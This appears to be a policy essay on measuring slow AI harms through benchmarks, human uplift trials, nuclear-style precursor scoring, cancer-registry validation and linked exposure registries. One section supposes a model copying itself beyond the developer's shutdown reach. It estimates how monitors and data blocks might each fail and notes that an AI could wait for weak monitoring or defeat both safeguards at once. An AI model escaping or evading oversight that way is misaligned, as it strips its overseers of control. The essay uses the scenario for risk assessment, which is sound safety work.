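Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of a benchmark's self-harm prompts and 95.1% of its hateful or toxic ones. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm requests made up 0.05% of queries and hateful or toxic requests 0.14%. Multiplying these shares by the rates at which the model failed to refuse gives about 1.1 unrefused self-harm requests per 100,000 queries and 6.9 hateful or toxic ones. The model failed to refuse hateful prompts roughly twice as often as self-harm prompts on the benchmark, but by this estimate there would be more than six times as many unrefused hateful requests in use. The estimate is still a proxy, because it is only accurate if real requests are as easy to refuse as the test prompts, and it ignores what people did with the answers. One bad answer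 about self-harm might also do more damage than six hateful answers.

Exposure can matter even more when comparing companies. The reviewers built a test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both responded inadequately 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for the OpenAI model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. Neither figure counts teenagers who came to harm. A regulator deciding which product to examine first needs the burden estimate rather than the failure rate, which is the figure a parent needs when choosing a chatbot.

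Adding steps to a calculation adds uncertainty. Yu and colleagues multiply five factors, including a model's failure rate and the share of infringements that end in court, to estimate what copyright violations might cost a medium-sized AI platform. Their estimate is about $10,000 a year, which they offer only as a rough illustration. If every factor were three times too low, the true cost would be 243 times as high, or about $2.4 million.

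Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) proposes a simpler check, which is to compare what the developer claims with what the test measured. A high refusal rate supports the claim that a model refuses prompts like those in the test, but not the claim that it will not help anyone build a weapon, since people can rephrase a request or split it into harmless-looking parts.

### Trials with people and records from real use

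Trials of people using AI get closer to the harm than tests of the AI alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing people who have ordinary tools such as web search, an AI system working alone, and people working with the AI. The main result is the "uplift ratio", the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. If 5% succeed without AI and 25% succeed with it, the ratio is 5. Comparing people who use the AI with the AI alone shows whether they contribute anything or merely pass on its answer.

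Vaccaro and colleagues want these trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be dangerous, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. The example just given would need about 80 people in each of the two human groups. A harder task, where success rises from 1% to 5%, would need about 470 per group, even though the increase is also fivefold.

No ethical trial can ask people to make a biological weapon, so researchers have to substitute a safe task that requires similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking that results on the safe task predict results on similar tasks. Their example of a passing standard is explaining more than 25% of the variation. That is a low bar, since a task could pass with nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and the dangerous task itself would still be untested.

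The trials also take months, while new models appear much faster. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose using older trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then estimating a new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run new trials as spot checks or when the estimate was worrying. This saves time, but the assessment again starts from benchmark scores, and the estimate will be wrong if a new model helps people in ways its scores do not reflect.

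Some harms become visible only in real use. Weidinger and colleagues cite the US reporting system for vaccine side effects, which helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Officials then issued a warning and changed the dosing advice for males aged 12 to 17. Such reports can reveal an unexpected harm, but they can't be used to calculate its rate without knowing how many cases went unreported. Logs of real conversations show how often the model wrote a given kind of response, but not what happened to the user afterwards.

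Following users for years comes closest to measuring the true outcome, but researchers have done little of it. Weidinger and colleagues say that understanding the risks of long, personalised use will take more long-term studies than anyone has published. Even if the model is replaced before such a study ends, the study can show which early measures predicted the harm, so developers can use those measures on later models.

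### Scoring near misses

Events that came close to a catastrophe are informative even when nobody can count the catastrophes themselves in time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has analysed such events since 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. It calls them precursors and scores each one by the probability that it would have led to reactor core damage.

The calculation uses an event tree, a diagram of what has to go wrong, step by step, for an event to become an accident. In a simplified example, a plant loses its outside power supply, and the core is damaged only if both backup generators fail and staff then do not restore power in time. The first generator fails 1 time in 50. The second fails 1 time in 10 when the first has failed, because the two share some weaknesses. Staff fail to restore power in time 1 time in 20. Multiplying these gives a probability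 of core damage of 1 in 10,000. If the first generator actually failed during the event, its factor becomes 1 and the score rises to 1 in 200.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* uses a second calculation for equipment that was broken while nothing else went wrong. Suppose the first generator was broken for 90 days, and the plant loses outside power once every 50 years on average. The chance of losing power during those 90 days is about 0.5%. The broken generator would have raised the probability of core damage after a power loss from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200. Multiplying the 0.5% by that increase gives an added risk of about 1 in 40,000.

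An event generally counts as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, although the threshold is higher at some plants for events such as power losses. The NRC calls a precursor "important" if it scores 1 in 10,000 or higher, and "significant" at 1 in 1,000 or higher.

Nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Analysts examined 24 events in detail and identified ten precursors, or near misses, including one from an inspection. From 2015 to 2024, they found 74 precursors, two of which accounted for about 65% of the total risk. The average risk of those two was about 67 times the average for the other 72, a difference that a plain count would not have shown.

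The scores can be only as accurate as the event trees. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, explains that the first trees covered just four kinds of initial event and treated different plants as nearly identical. Analysts improved the trees over decades, but a sequence that nobody thought to include could still be missing. Engineers can, however, check individual parts of a tree, such as how often generators fail to start, without waiting for an accident.

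### What an AI version would need

Precursor analysis suits sudden accidents that happen only when several safeguards fail. It is much less useful for harms such as gradual loss of skill, which may have no distinct moment when a safeguard nearly failed.

An AI developer would first have to define the equivalent of core damage, such as a model copying itself to computers that the developer cannot shut down. It would then list the safeguards and estimate how often each one fails. Suppose monitoring software misses 1 attempt in 20, a block on outgoing data fails 1 time in 50, and staff fail to stop the copying in time in 1 case out of 10. An attempt would then succeed 1 time in 10,000. If the software missed an attempt but the block stopped it, the event would score 1 in 500.

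Estimating a failure rate requires records of successes as well as failures. Early nuclear analysts divided the number of failures by the number of times the equipment had to work, both in tests and in normal operation. An AI developer could stage attempts to get past its monitoring software and count how many the software missed. By the 3/N rule, the developer would need about 3,000 staged attempts without a miss to be 95% confident that the miss rate was below 1 in 1,000.

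Multiplying the probabilities is harder to justify for AI. Generators can share a weakness, but an AI system might also recognise when the monitoring was weak and act then, or use one trick that defeated both the monitoring and the block. If the block failed whenever the monitoring did, an attempt would succeed 1 time in 200, 50 times as often as in the first calculation.

Frequent model releases also leave little data on each version. Nuclear analysts had a similar problem with individual plants. Sattison explains that a risk model that is too specific to one plant has too little data behind it, while one that is too general is less informative. For years the analysts compromised by grouping plants of similar design. AI developers could likewise pool data from models with similar abilities and safeguards, but they would have to check after each release that the new model still belonged in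 its group.

Finally, the method depends on people reporting what went wrong. US law requires nuclear plants to report safety failures in a standard format, and the NRC has inspectors permanently based at every plant, so an operator would find it hard to hide a failure. Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". At Texas City, the refinery's own business plan for 2005 acknowledged that staff left some incidents unreported because they feared the consequences. An AI version of the method would need a similar duty to report, and inspectors with enough access to notice omissions.

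Who did the scoring would also matter. The NRC's commissioners wanted the assessment of events to stay independent of licensing, according to the agency's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020). The equivalent in an AI company would be to have people outside the team that decides whether to release the model do the scoring.

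## Test the measure against recorded outcomes

Doctors chose the adenoma detection rate (ADR) because they reasoned that it should predict cancer. To test this, researchers compare each doctor's ADR with the cancers a registry later records among that doctor's patients. The same test works for any proxy if someone has kept records of both the early score and the late outcome and can link them.

### How to run the check

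Researchers begin by calculating the proxy for each operator, here each doctor. In their Californian study, Corley and colleagues calculated each doctor's ADR from screening examinations alone, so that it did not depend on how many high-risk patients the doctor saw. They then used it to predict cancers among all the doctor's patients, including those who came with symptoms. They left out doctors with fewer than 75 screening examinations. Even with 75, the measured ADR of a doctor whose true rate is 25% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Such noise usually makes a proxy look less predictive than it is, because chance ranks some doctors too high or too low.

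The next step is to link patients to later diagnoses. Van Toledo, IJspeert and colleagues (*Serrated polyp detection and risk of interval post-colonoscopy colorectal cancer*, 2022) matched Dutch screening records to the national cancer registry using national identification numbers. They received the data without identities to protect privacy, so they could not check patients' files to confirm doubtful cases. Corley and colleagues used the health care organisation's own registry and California's, and stopped counting a patient's person-years when the patient left the organisation.

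Researchers then exclude cancers that the examination detected. The Californian records contained 8,730 bowel cancers. Of these, 8,018 were diagnosed within six months of an examination and counted as detected, which left 712 (8.2%) as post-colonoscopy cancers. Including the detected cancers would have made the comparison meaningless, because a doctor who finds a cancer during the examination has done the job well. The researchers also excluded 41,882 examinations with less than six months of follow-up, which left 264,972 examinations.

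After that comes adjustment for differences between patients. In California, cancers appeared at a rate of 5.0 per 10,000 person-years after screening examinations, 8.0 after examinations for symptoms and other warning signs, and 8.9 after check-ups for earlier growths. A doctor who saw many returning patients would look worse than a colleague of equal skill. The usual tool is Cox regression, which models a patient's rate of cancer at any time after the examination as

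rate = baseline rate × exp(b × ADR + c × age + …)

with further terms for sex, other illnesses and the reason for the examination. The hazard ratio for one point of ADR is exp(b), so b = −0.0305 gives 0.97. Adjustment works only for what the records contain. Corley and colleagues had no data on how clean each bowel was or how far the doctor had advanced the instrument.

Finally, the analysis has to allow for clustering. A doctor's habits affect all of that doctor's patients, so their results are correlated, and treating them as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A standard approximation divides the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ is the correlation between two patients of the same doctor. The 136 Californian doctors averaged about 1,948 examinations each. If ρ were only 0.001, the divisor would be 2.95, and the 264,972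 examinations would carry as much information as about 90,000 independent ones. Corley and colleagues widened their margins of error to allow for this, while van Toledo and colleagues gave each doctor a separate random term in the model.

### Poland, 2010

The first check of the ADR against cancers came from a Polish screening programme. According to Healio's *Adenoma detection rate predicted risk for interval colorectal cancer after screening colonoscopy* (2012), 186 doctors examined 45,026 people, and 42 post-colonoscopy cancers appeared over 188,788 person-years. Compared with patients of doctors whose ADR was 20% or more, the hazard ratio was 10.9 for patients of doctors with an ADR below 11%, 10.8 for 11% to 14.9%, and 12.5 for 15% to 19.9%.

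These ratios are very large and very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the last one, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.5 to 103. Corley and colleagues point out that only 14% of the Polish doctors, about 26 people, had reached 20%. We would expect intervals this wide if the comparison group had only one cancer. In that case, a second cancer would have cut all three ratios roughly in half.

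So the study gave good reason to worry about doctors below 20%, but almost no information about differences among doctors above that threshold. It grouped them all together, and their patients had too few cancers to distinguish a doctor at 22% from one at 40%. Doctors at 18% looked no better than doctors at 9%, which suggested that cancer risk dropped sharply at 20%, but the confidence intervals were too wide to rule out a steady decline.

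Of the 42 cancers, 39 occurred in people in whom the doctor had found no adenoma. This is limited evidence that doctors missed something, because when most doctors have ADRs below 20%, they will probably find no adenoma in more than four in five of all the people screened.

The Polish researchers also tested a rival measure, the share of examinations in which the doctor reaches the far end of the colon. It did not predict cancer, even though doctors cannot inspect parts of the colon they don't reach. But the study included only 42 cancers, so this was weak evidence against the measure, and Jain and colleagues cite studies that link incomplete examinations to later cancers in the upper colon. The cheaper polyp measures also had mixed results. Corley and colleagues describe two studies of how often doctors removed polyps of any kind. In one, patients had fewer cancers if their doctors removed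 polyps more often, but in the other this held only for the upper colon.

### California, 2014

Corley and colleagues studied 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 gastroenterologists, whom they divided into fifths by adenoma detection rate (ADR). Their data included 17 times as many cancers as the Polish team's, and more than 80% of the doctors had ADRs of at least 20%.

| Doctors' ADR | Cancers | Cancers per 10,000 person-years | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
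|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4% to 19.1% | 186 | 9.8 | 1 (comparison group) |
| 19.1% to 23.9% | 144 | 8.6 | 0.93 (0.70 to 1.23) |
| 23.9% to 28.4% | 139 | 8.0 | 0.85 (0.68 to 1.06) |
| 28.4% to 33.5% | 167 | 7.0 | 0.70 (0.54 to 0.91) |
| 33.5% to 52.5% | 76 | 4.8 | 0.52 (0.39 to 0.69) |

The cancer rate fell at every step, with no sharp drop at an ADR of 20%. Patients of doctors in the second fifth did only slightly better than those of doctors in the lowest, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Across the whole range, each extra percentage point of ADR went with a 3% lower rate of cancer, and this association did not level off at high ADRs. The pattern was similar for men and women and for the upper and lower colon.

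The study also covered 255 cancers that had spread by diagnosis and 147 deaths. For patients of doctors in the top fifth by ADR, compared with the bottom fifth, the hazard ratio was 0.43 for advanced cancers and 0.38 for fatal ones. These results make it unlikely that the ADR merely predicts how many harmless tumours get counted. Corley and colleagues also found fewer cancers among the patients of doctors who find more adenomas, even though those doctors tend to call patients back sooner, which should, if anything, turn up more cancers.

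They expressed the difference between the top and bottom fifths as one cancer prevented over ten years for every 213 colonoscopies. The lowest fifth had 9.8 cancers per 10,000 person-years, or 98 per 10,000 patients over a decade. A hazard ratio of 0.52 means 48% fewer cancers, and 98 × 0.48 is about 47. Dividing 10,000 by 47 gives 213. The two ends of the confidence interval would give 167 and 329. The estimate depends on the yearly rate holding steady for ten years, much longer than the study followed most patients.

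### What ten points are worth

Each point multiplies the rate by 0.97, so ten points multiply it by 0.97^10, or 0.74. A doctor at 35% would have about 26% fewer cancers among his patients than a doctor at 25%, or between 18% and 34% fewer given the confidence interval. The median doctors in the lowest and highest fifths were 22.3 points apart. For that gap, the same arithmetic gives a hazard ratio of 0.51, close to the 0.52 the researchers observed.

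This comparison is between doctors, so it does not show that a doctor who raises his ADR from 25% to 35% will prevent a quarter of his patients' cancers. Doctors with high ADRs may also be better in other ways. Corley and colleagues suggest that they may remove growths more completely, in which case some of the benefit comes from better removal. If that accounted for half of the 26% reduction, a doctor who learned to spot more adenomas but still left pieces of them behind would gain only the other half. The "one in 213" figure has the same weakness, since it describes a doctor moving from the lowest fifth to the highest, but the analysis did not require any doctor to make that move. Corley and colleagues called for studies of whether raising the ADR improves outcomes, and *Increased Rate of Adenoma Detection Associates With Reduced Risk of Colorectal Cancer* (2017) examined that question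 in Poland.

### Later checks

*Association of Physician Adenoma Detection Rates with Postcolonoscopy Colorectal Cancer* (Schottinger, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with 852,624 colonoscopies that had not detected cancer, performed by 383 doctors between 2011 and 2017. The patients developed 619 cancers over 2.4 million person-years. Again, each additional percentage point of ADR was associated with a 3% lower rate of later cancer. Patients of doctors at or above the median ADR of 28.3% had 1.79 cancers per 10,000 person-years, compared with 3.10 for patients of doctors below it.

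Schottinger and colleagues used only the ADR from the calendar year before each patient's examination, which is closer to how a clinic would use the measure. Corley and colleagues had given each doctor one ADR for the whole study, so a patient examined in 1999 could be matched with a score that depended partly on the doctor's work in 2009. One year's score is noisier, and doctors could qualify with as few as 25 screening examinations a year, according to The Hospitalist. At that number, the standard error is about 9 points for a doctor with an average ADR. The link was as strong as before despite the extra noise, which is reassuring.

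The replication was not fully independent. One of its three health care organisations was the one that Corley and colleagues had studied, so some of the same doctors probably appear in both studies. Lee, one of the replication's investigators, reports in *Time to Increase Adenoma Detection Rate Benchmarks for Screening Colonoscopies* that risk was lowest among patients of doctors with ADRs between 35% and 39.9%, with a hazard ratio of 0.41 compared with patients of doctors below 20%. Lee adds that too few doctors exceeded 40% to tell whether still higher rates prevent more cancers. The replication also counted some serrated lesions in the ADR, so its percentages are not quite comparable with earlier ones.

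The relative result was much more similar across the two American studies than the absolute one. Cancers were about a third as common in the later study, at 2.6 per 10,000 person-years compared with 7.7. Over seven years, patients of doctors in the upper half had 12.2 fewer cancers per 10,000 colonoscopies than patients of doctors in the lower half, or one fewer for every 820. The earlier "one in 213" came from a wider comparison, between the top and bottom fifths over ten years, but even that comparison would have shown a smaller absolute difference in the later population because cancer was rarer.

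European programmes that offer colonoscopy after a positive stool test also found that lower ADRs went with more cancers, but the size of the effect varied. In north-eastern Italy, patients of doctors with the lowest ADRs had 2.35 times the risk of those whose doctors had the highest, according to ACP Gastroenterology's *Adenoma detection rate inversely associated with postcolonoscopy colorectal cancer after FIT screening* (2023). ACP Gastroenterology's *Adenoma detection rate after positive FIT associated with interval cancer risk* (2022) reports that in the Netherlands, the expected number of cancers after five years was about 2 per 1,000 patients for doctors with an ADR of 70%, compared with more than 4.5 for doctors at 55%. Each extra point of ADR therefore went with a fall in risk of over 5%, compared with 3% in the American data. The 55% ADR that went with more than double the cancers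 in the Netherlands would have been the highest in California. A registry check therefore validates a measure for a particular group of patients, and its thresholds and slopes may not apply to another.

In all of these studies, half or more of the patients had only a few years of follow-up. In *Higher adenoma detection rates at screening associated with lower long-term colorectal cancer*, Cross, Robbins and colleagues followed participants for a median of 17 years in a British trial of flexible sigmoidoscopy, which uses a shorter instrument that reaches only the lower part of the bowel. At each of the 13 centres one doctor did most of the examinations, so they sorted the centres by that doctor's ADR. The average ADR was 15% in the high group, 12% in the middle group and 9% in the low group.

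Cross and colleagues compared the 40,085 people who had the examination with the trial's control group. For cancers in the lower bowel, the hazard ratio was 0.34 at the high-detecting centres and 0.55 at the low-detecting ones. For deaths from those cancers, it was 0.22 and 0.54. Screening helped in both groups of centres, and it helped more where doctors found more adenomas. When the researchers counted cancers anywhere in the bowel, the hazard ratios were closer, at 0.58 and 0.72, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. This would be expected if the added cancers were beyond the instrument's reach.

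People who attend screening are often healthier than those who do not, which probably makes the results look better in all three groups but does not obviously explain the gap between them. The bigger weakness is that the comparison relies on 13 centres, which may have differed in other ways. Still, the trial is good evidence that the advantage of a careful examination lasts well beyond the first few years.

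### The cancers that a high ADR did not prevent

A measure can predict a harm well on average but miss one of the ways the harm arises. Van Toledo and colleagues used 305 cancers that followed 239,217 Dutch colonoscopies to test whether it matters that the adenoma detection rate (ADR) omits serrated lesions.

For each of 441 doctors, the researchers calculated the share of colonoscopies that found at least one serrated polyp in the upper colon. Counting every kind of serrated polyp avoided the pathologists' disagreements, and counting only those in the upper colon excluded the many harmless ones lower down. The median share was 11.9%, and each additional percentage point was associated with a 7% lower rate of cancer. The share correlated only moderately with the ADR (0.59), so the researchers divided the doctors at the median of each measure and compared the four groups.

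| | Serrated detection above the median | Serrated detection below the median |
|---|---|---|
| ADR above the median | 163 doctors, hazard ratio 1 (comparison group) | 58 doctors, hazard ratio 1.79 |
| ADR below the median | 57 doctors, hazard ratio 1.97 | 163 doctors, hazard ratio 2.55 |

Based on adenoma detection rate (ADR) alone, 221 doctors were in the better half. But patients of 58 of these doctors, about one in four, developed cancer at a rate 79% higher than patients of the other 163. The 58 doctors' results were nearly as bad as those of doctors with low ADRs who found many serrated polyps. All of these doctors had already passed a strict national accreditation, which requires an ADR of at least 30%.

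The four-way split separates the two measures fairly crudely, because the 58 doctors may also have had lower ADRs than the 163, even though both groups were above the median. The extra cancers also may not have grown from serrated lesions. If they did, finding more of these lesions in the upper colon should mainly prevent cancers there. But in the Dutch data, the link was at least as strong for the lower colon, with a 9% reduction per point, compared with 6% for the upper colon. Doctors who find subtle growths may be more careful in general, and the second measure would then reflect a kind of care that the ADR doesn't.

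*Sessile Serrated Lesion Detection Rate and Colorectal Cancer Risk and Mortality* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern that fits the biology better. The study covered 50 gastroenterologists and 562 later cancers in a Californian health system. Patients whose doctors were in the top quarter for serrated lesion detection had a hazard ratio for later cancer of 0.69, compared with patients whose doctors were in the bottom quarter. The ratio was 0.51 for the upper colon and 0.93 for the lower colon, where the result was indistinguishable from no effect.

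The paper concludes that serrated detection predicts cancer independently of the ADR, but the evidence is weak. There was no clear link between serrated detection and cancer in either group when doctors were divided at an ADR of 35%, or in screening and follow-up examinations, as opposed to those for symptoms or a positive stool test. The paper also applies each doctor's rate from 2015 to 2021 to examinations as far back as 2000, so for many patients the supposedly early measure came years after the examination it was meant to grade. The Dutch study remains the stronger reason to track both measures.

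Researchers found this gap by examining the harm that still occurred among patients of doctors who scored well on the ADR, and asking what those doctors had in common. A single hazard ratio for the ADR would not have revealed it. Anyone validating a proxy for an AI harm could likewise examine the cases of harm that followed good eval scores and look for what they had in common.

### How long validation took

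The US task force proposed the adenoma detection rate (ADR) in 2002. Polish researchers checked it against recorded outcomes in 2010, Californian researchers did so in 2014, and Dutch researchers tested its blind spot in 2022. In 2014, Corley and colleagues noted that data were still lacking to validate the targets then in force, 25% for men and 15% for women.

On the same timetable, an AI measure introduced at the start of 2027 would get its first small check against outcomes in 2035 and a convincing one in 2039. If models last about fourteen months, the first check would come about seven models later. Until then, developers and regulators would be relying on an argument that the score predicts harm, much as doctors relied on an argument for the ADR in 2005.

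Validation could be faster for a popular AI product. If a harm takes two years to appear, a first check might be possible after three or four years.

The small number of operators is harder to fix. Corley and colleagues could compare 136 doctors with widely different scores, whereas a study of AI might have only ten models. By the clustering formula, ten models with a million users each and the same ρ of 0.001 would provide only about as much information as 10,000 independent users, and adding more users per model would barely increase that. With ten models, researchers could also adjust for few other differences between them, such as one being popular with schoolchildren and another with programmers. It would be better to compare many versions, settings and groups of users, provided that their early scores really differ.

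Corley and colleagues did not have to wait twelve years for their data, because the health care organisation already had electronic records of who had examined whom and what the laboratory had found. The examinations they used went back to 1998, four years before anyone proposed the ADR as a standard. A research team in 2035 could study the AI models of 2027 in the same way only if somebody had kept comparable records.

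## Keep the records that AI harms will need

Cancer researchers had records of both exposure and outcomes, and permission to link them. For AI, hospitals, schools and tax offices record what happens to people, but not whether those people used a chatbot. The records of chatbot use are in logs that developers keep for their own purposes and can delete. There is no routine, lawful way to link these logs to the outcome records.

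The exposure record is the most urgent of these, because it can disappear. In 2035, a school authority will probably still have its exam results from 2027. But if a developer deletes its 2027 logs in 2029, nobody will be able to work out which students used which model.

### What to record about use

For most purposes, one row per person, per month and per model would be enough.

| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
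|---|---|---|
| Coded identity | A random number that stands for one person | Nobody can link use to outcomes |
| Model version | The exact version, not just the product's name | Researchers blame or clear several models together |
| Dates | March 2027 | Nobody can tell whether the damage came before or after the use |
| Amount of use | 22 days, 31 hours | Someone who tried the product once counts the same as a daily user |
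| Kind of use | 80% homework, 20% companionship | Harmless uses hide a harmful one |
| Safeguards active | Settings for under-18s on | Nobody can tell whether a safeguard worked |

The kind of use matters because a harm may affect only a small share of users. Suppose a chatbot doubles the risk of some illness among people who use it for companionship, and they make up a tenth of its users. The rate among all users would rise by only 10%, and researchers could easily miss that increase or put it down to chance.

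This record would be small enough to fit on a phone. If each person uses one model a month, a million people would generate 36 million rows over three years, or 3.6 gigabytes at 100 bytes a row. The record would also contain no conversations, since a developer could label the kind of use automatically and keep only the label.

Some developers will have to collect similar data anyway. The *Post-market monitoring guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has annexes of indicators on the AI system, its infrastructure, users' actions and security. The indicators on users' actions could supply part of the exposure record if the developer stored them by person and not only as totals.

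Developers should also keep a copy of each model and its eval scores from before release, since those scores are the proxies that researchers will later want to validate. With the copy, researchers could run a test invented in 2032 on a model from 2027 and see whether the test would have predicted the harm. If a developer gives some randomly chosen users a new version early, it should record who they were, because a comparison between randomly chosen groups is much more convincing than one between people who chose different products.

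No developer can build a good comparison group from its own logs, because it can't see who uses a rival's product. Suppose 2% of AI users suffer a harm, compared with 1% of people who use no AI, so the true ratio is 2. If half of a developer's "non-users" use an equally harmful rival, 1.5% of them will suffer the harm, and the measured ratio falls to 1.33. If 80% use the rival, it falls to 1.11. The 80% figure is realistic, since about that share of the Chinese students described earlier took up AI tools. A registry therefore has to cover several developers and include some people who use no AI.

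### Where the outcomes are

Different harms show up in different records, and each kind of record has gaps.

| Suspected harm | Outcome record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mental illness | Diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital admissions | People who never see a doctor |
| Loss of skill among students | Closed-book exam results | Skills that exams do not test, and people who have left school |
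| Loss of work or income | Tax and social insurance records | The reason for the loss |
| Flaws in AI-written code | Security advisories and the history of code changes | Flaws that nobody has found yet |

Nearly everyone with bowel cancer eventually sees a doctor, and a pathologist confirms the diagnosis. Mental illness is harder to count, and AI could change how many cases are recorded. Suppose 12 in 1,000 heavy chatbot users become depressed, compared with 10 in 1,000 other people. Suppose also that only 40% of the depressed heavy users see a doctor, because some talk to the chatbot instead, compared with 60% of the other depressed people. Health records will then show 4.8 cases per 1,000 heavy users and 6 per 1,000 other people, so the chatbot would appear to protect people from depression while causing it. Researchers can check for this by interviewing a random sample of people from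 both groups, whether or not they have seen a doctor.

Records from before the exposure are valuable too. Past exam results or prescriptions would show whether users and non-users already differed.

### Link the records without exposing people

A log of someone's chatbot use is sensitive, and so is a medical history. It is possible to link them without letting any one organisation see both alongside the person's name:

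1. The developer sends a linkage office its users' names and dates of birth, but nothing about their use of the product.
2. The health service sends the office its patients' names and dates of birth, but no diagnoses.
3. The office matches the people and gives each one a random code, which it returns to the developer and the health service.
4. The developer and the health service each replace the names with the codes and send their data to a secure research centre.

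The office must give a code to every user, including those it could not match. Otherwise the developer would learn which of its users appear in the health service's list. The research centre should also release only totals, because a detailed monthly pattern of use might identify somebody even without a name.

Matching is the weakest step. The Dutch cancer researchers had national identification numbers, but an AI developer may have only an email address, and a whole family may share one account. People who agree to take part could supply better details, but the registry would then depend on consent.

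Requiring consent protects users' choice, and it need not bias the results badly if users are asked when they first open an account, before any harm could influence their answer. But those who consent may be healthier or more cautious than those who refuse. Including everyone who does not opt out would give more complete data, though this is harder to justify for intimate conversations with a chatbot than for cancer diagnoses. A reasonable compromise is to make developers keep the basic exposure record for everyone, and to link it to outcomes only for people who consent. If 5% of a service's ten million users consented, the registry would still have 500,000 people. Users under 18 would usually need a parent's consent as well, and teenagers whose use is most worrying may be the least willing to ask for it.

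European law does not yet make it easy to keep a registry of delayed harm. In July 2026, the European Union amended the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, to add a new permission to process sensitive personal data, but only for detecting and correcting bias. The organisation using the data may not pass it to anyone else, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias or the storage period has ended. A registry has to share data and keep it for years, so it would need another legal basis, such as the research provisions of data protection law or a new statute.

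### Who should hold the registry

A developer is the cheapest choice to keep the records, since it already has the exposure data and knows what each version of its product did. But it also has a reason to avoid finding harm, and it could change its definitions after seeing early results or delete the data when it retires the product. Its records would also lack data on people who use rivals' products.

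A regulator can compel developers to cooperate. Under the July 2026 amendments, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises many general-purpose AI products, can order companies to keep the data it considers necessary to check their compliance with the Act. That power could save some logs from deletion, but it is a poor basis for a registry. The AI Office may use what it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the Act, and whether chatbots weaken students' skills, for example, may have nothing to do with compliance. Users might also object to a government agency keeping records of their AI use.

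An independent body, similar to a cancer registry, is the best of the three. It could combine data from several developers, let outside researchers test each other's findings, and outlast any one company. But unless the law required developers to supply data, it would get records only from those willing to share them, who may have the least to hide. The most workable arrangement would be for the independent body to hold the linked data and the regulator to make developers contribute. Publishing the definitions and planned comparisons in advance would make it harder for anyone, including the registry's own staff, to choose the analysis that gives the answer they want.

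### What the law requires now

No major AI law creates such a registry. European and US laws mostly require developers to report incidents, and a slow harm may never produce one. Two hypothetical cases help show how these laws would apply. In the first, a general-purpose assistant gradually weakens the unaided skills of thousands of students. In the second, one user develops a serious mental illness after a year of heavy use.

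| Law | When it applies | Time allowed for a report | Gradual loss of skill | One serious illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Reporting from August 2026, but most rules for these systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | 2, 10 or 15 days | Almost certainly not | Possibly, if the assistant counts as high-risk |
| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | Now | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Probably not | Possibly |
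| California's SB 53 | Now | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | No | No |

**The EU's rules for high-risk systems** have the most detailed monitoring duty. These systems include AI that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. A general homework assistant would not usually qualify. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that providers must actively collect and analyse data on high-risk systems' performance "throughout their lifetime". This means the lifetime of the AI system, not of its users, so the duty can end before a slow harm appears.

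The European Union postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, along with the main requirements for them, to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not list the articles on monitoring and incident reporting among the postponed parts, so those duties have formally applied since August 2026, but it is unclear whom they bind before the classification rules apply. Systems already on the market when those rules take effect come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

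The amendments also delayed and weakened a requirement that could help standardise the records. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The Commission now has until September 2, 2027, and only has to issue guidance that includes a template. The Commission could still include a minimum exposure record in that template, which would be one of the simplest ways to get developers to keep one.

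Reporting serious incidents is a separate duty. These are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a serious psychological disease as serious harm to health if it stops someone from carrying on significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. That would cover the second case if the system were high-risk.

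But the draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. An assistant that gives students correct answers, as its developer intended, has not deviated, even if the students learn less. Medical device law has a wider definition, quoted in the same draft, which includes "any undesirable side-effect". The OECD's definition of an AI incident is also wider, because it includes a "series of events" and requires only that the use of an AI system led to harm, not that anything malfunctioned. The Commission aims to align its rules with the OECD's where possible, so adopting the OECD's wording in the final guidance would be a natural way to include slow harms.

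Proof of cause is another obstacle. The draft treats an incident as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, or if it was reasonably likely or more probable that it would not have. Slow harms usually show up as a higher rate in a group, and nobody can tell which members of the group would have been fine otherwise. As an approximation, the share of cases among users that the exposure caused is

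share caused = (rate ratio − 1) / rate ratio

If heavy users fall ill 1.5 times as often as similar people, about one third of those who fall ill, or 1,000 out of 3,000, would have stayed well without the AI. Yet for each of the 3,000, the AI was probably not the cause. A provider that applied the "more probable" test to one person at a time would therefore report none of them. The test would favour reporting only if heavy users fell ill more than twice as often as similar people. A looser reading of "reasonably likely" might include some cases, but somebody would first have to compare the rates, and that takes the linked records that the law does not require.

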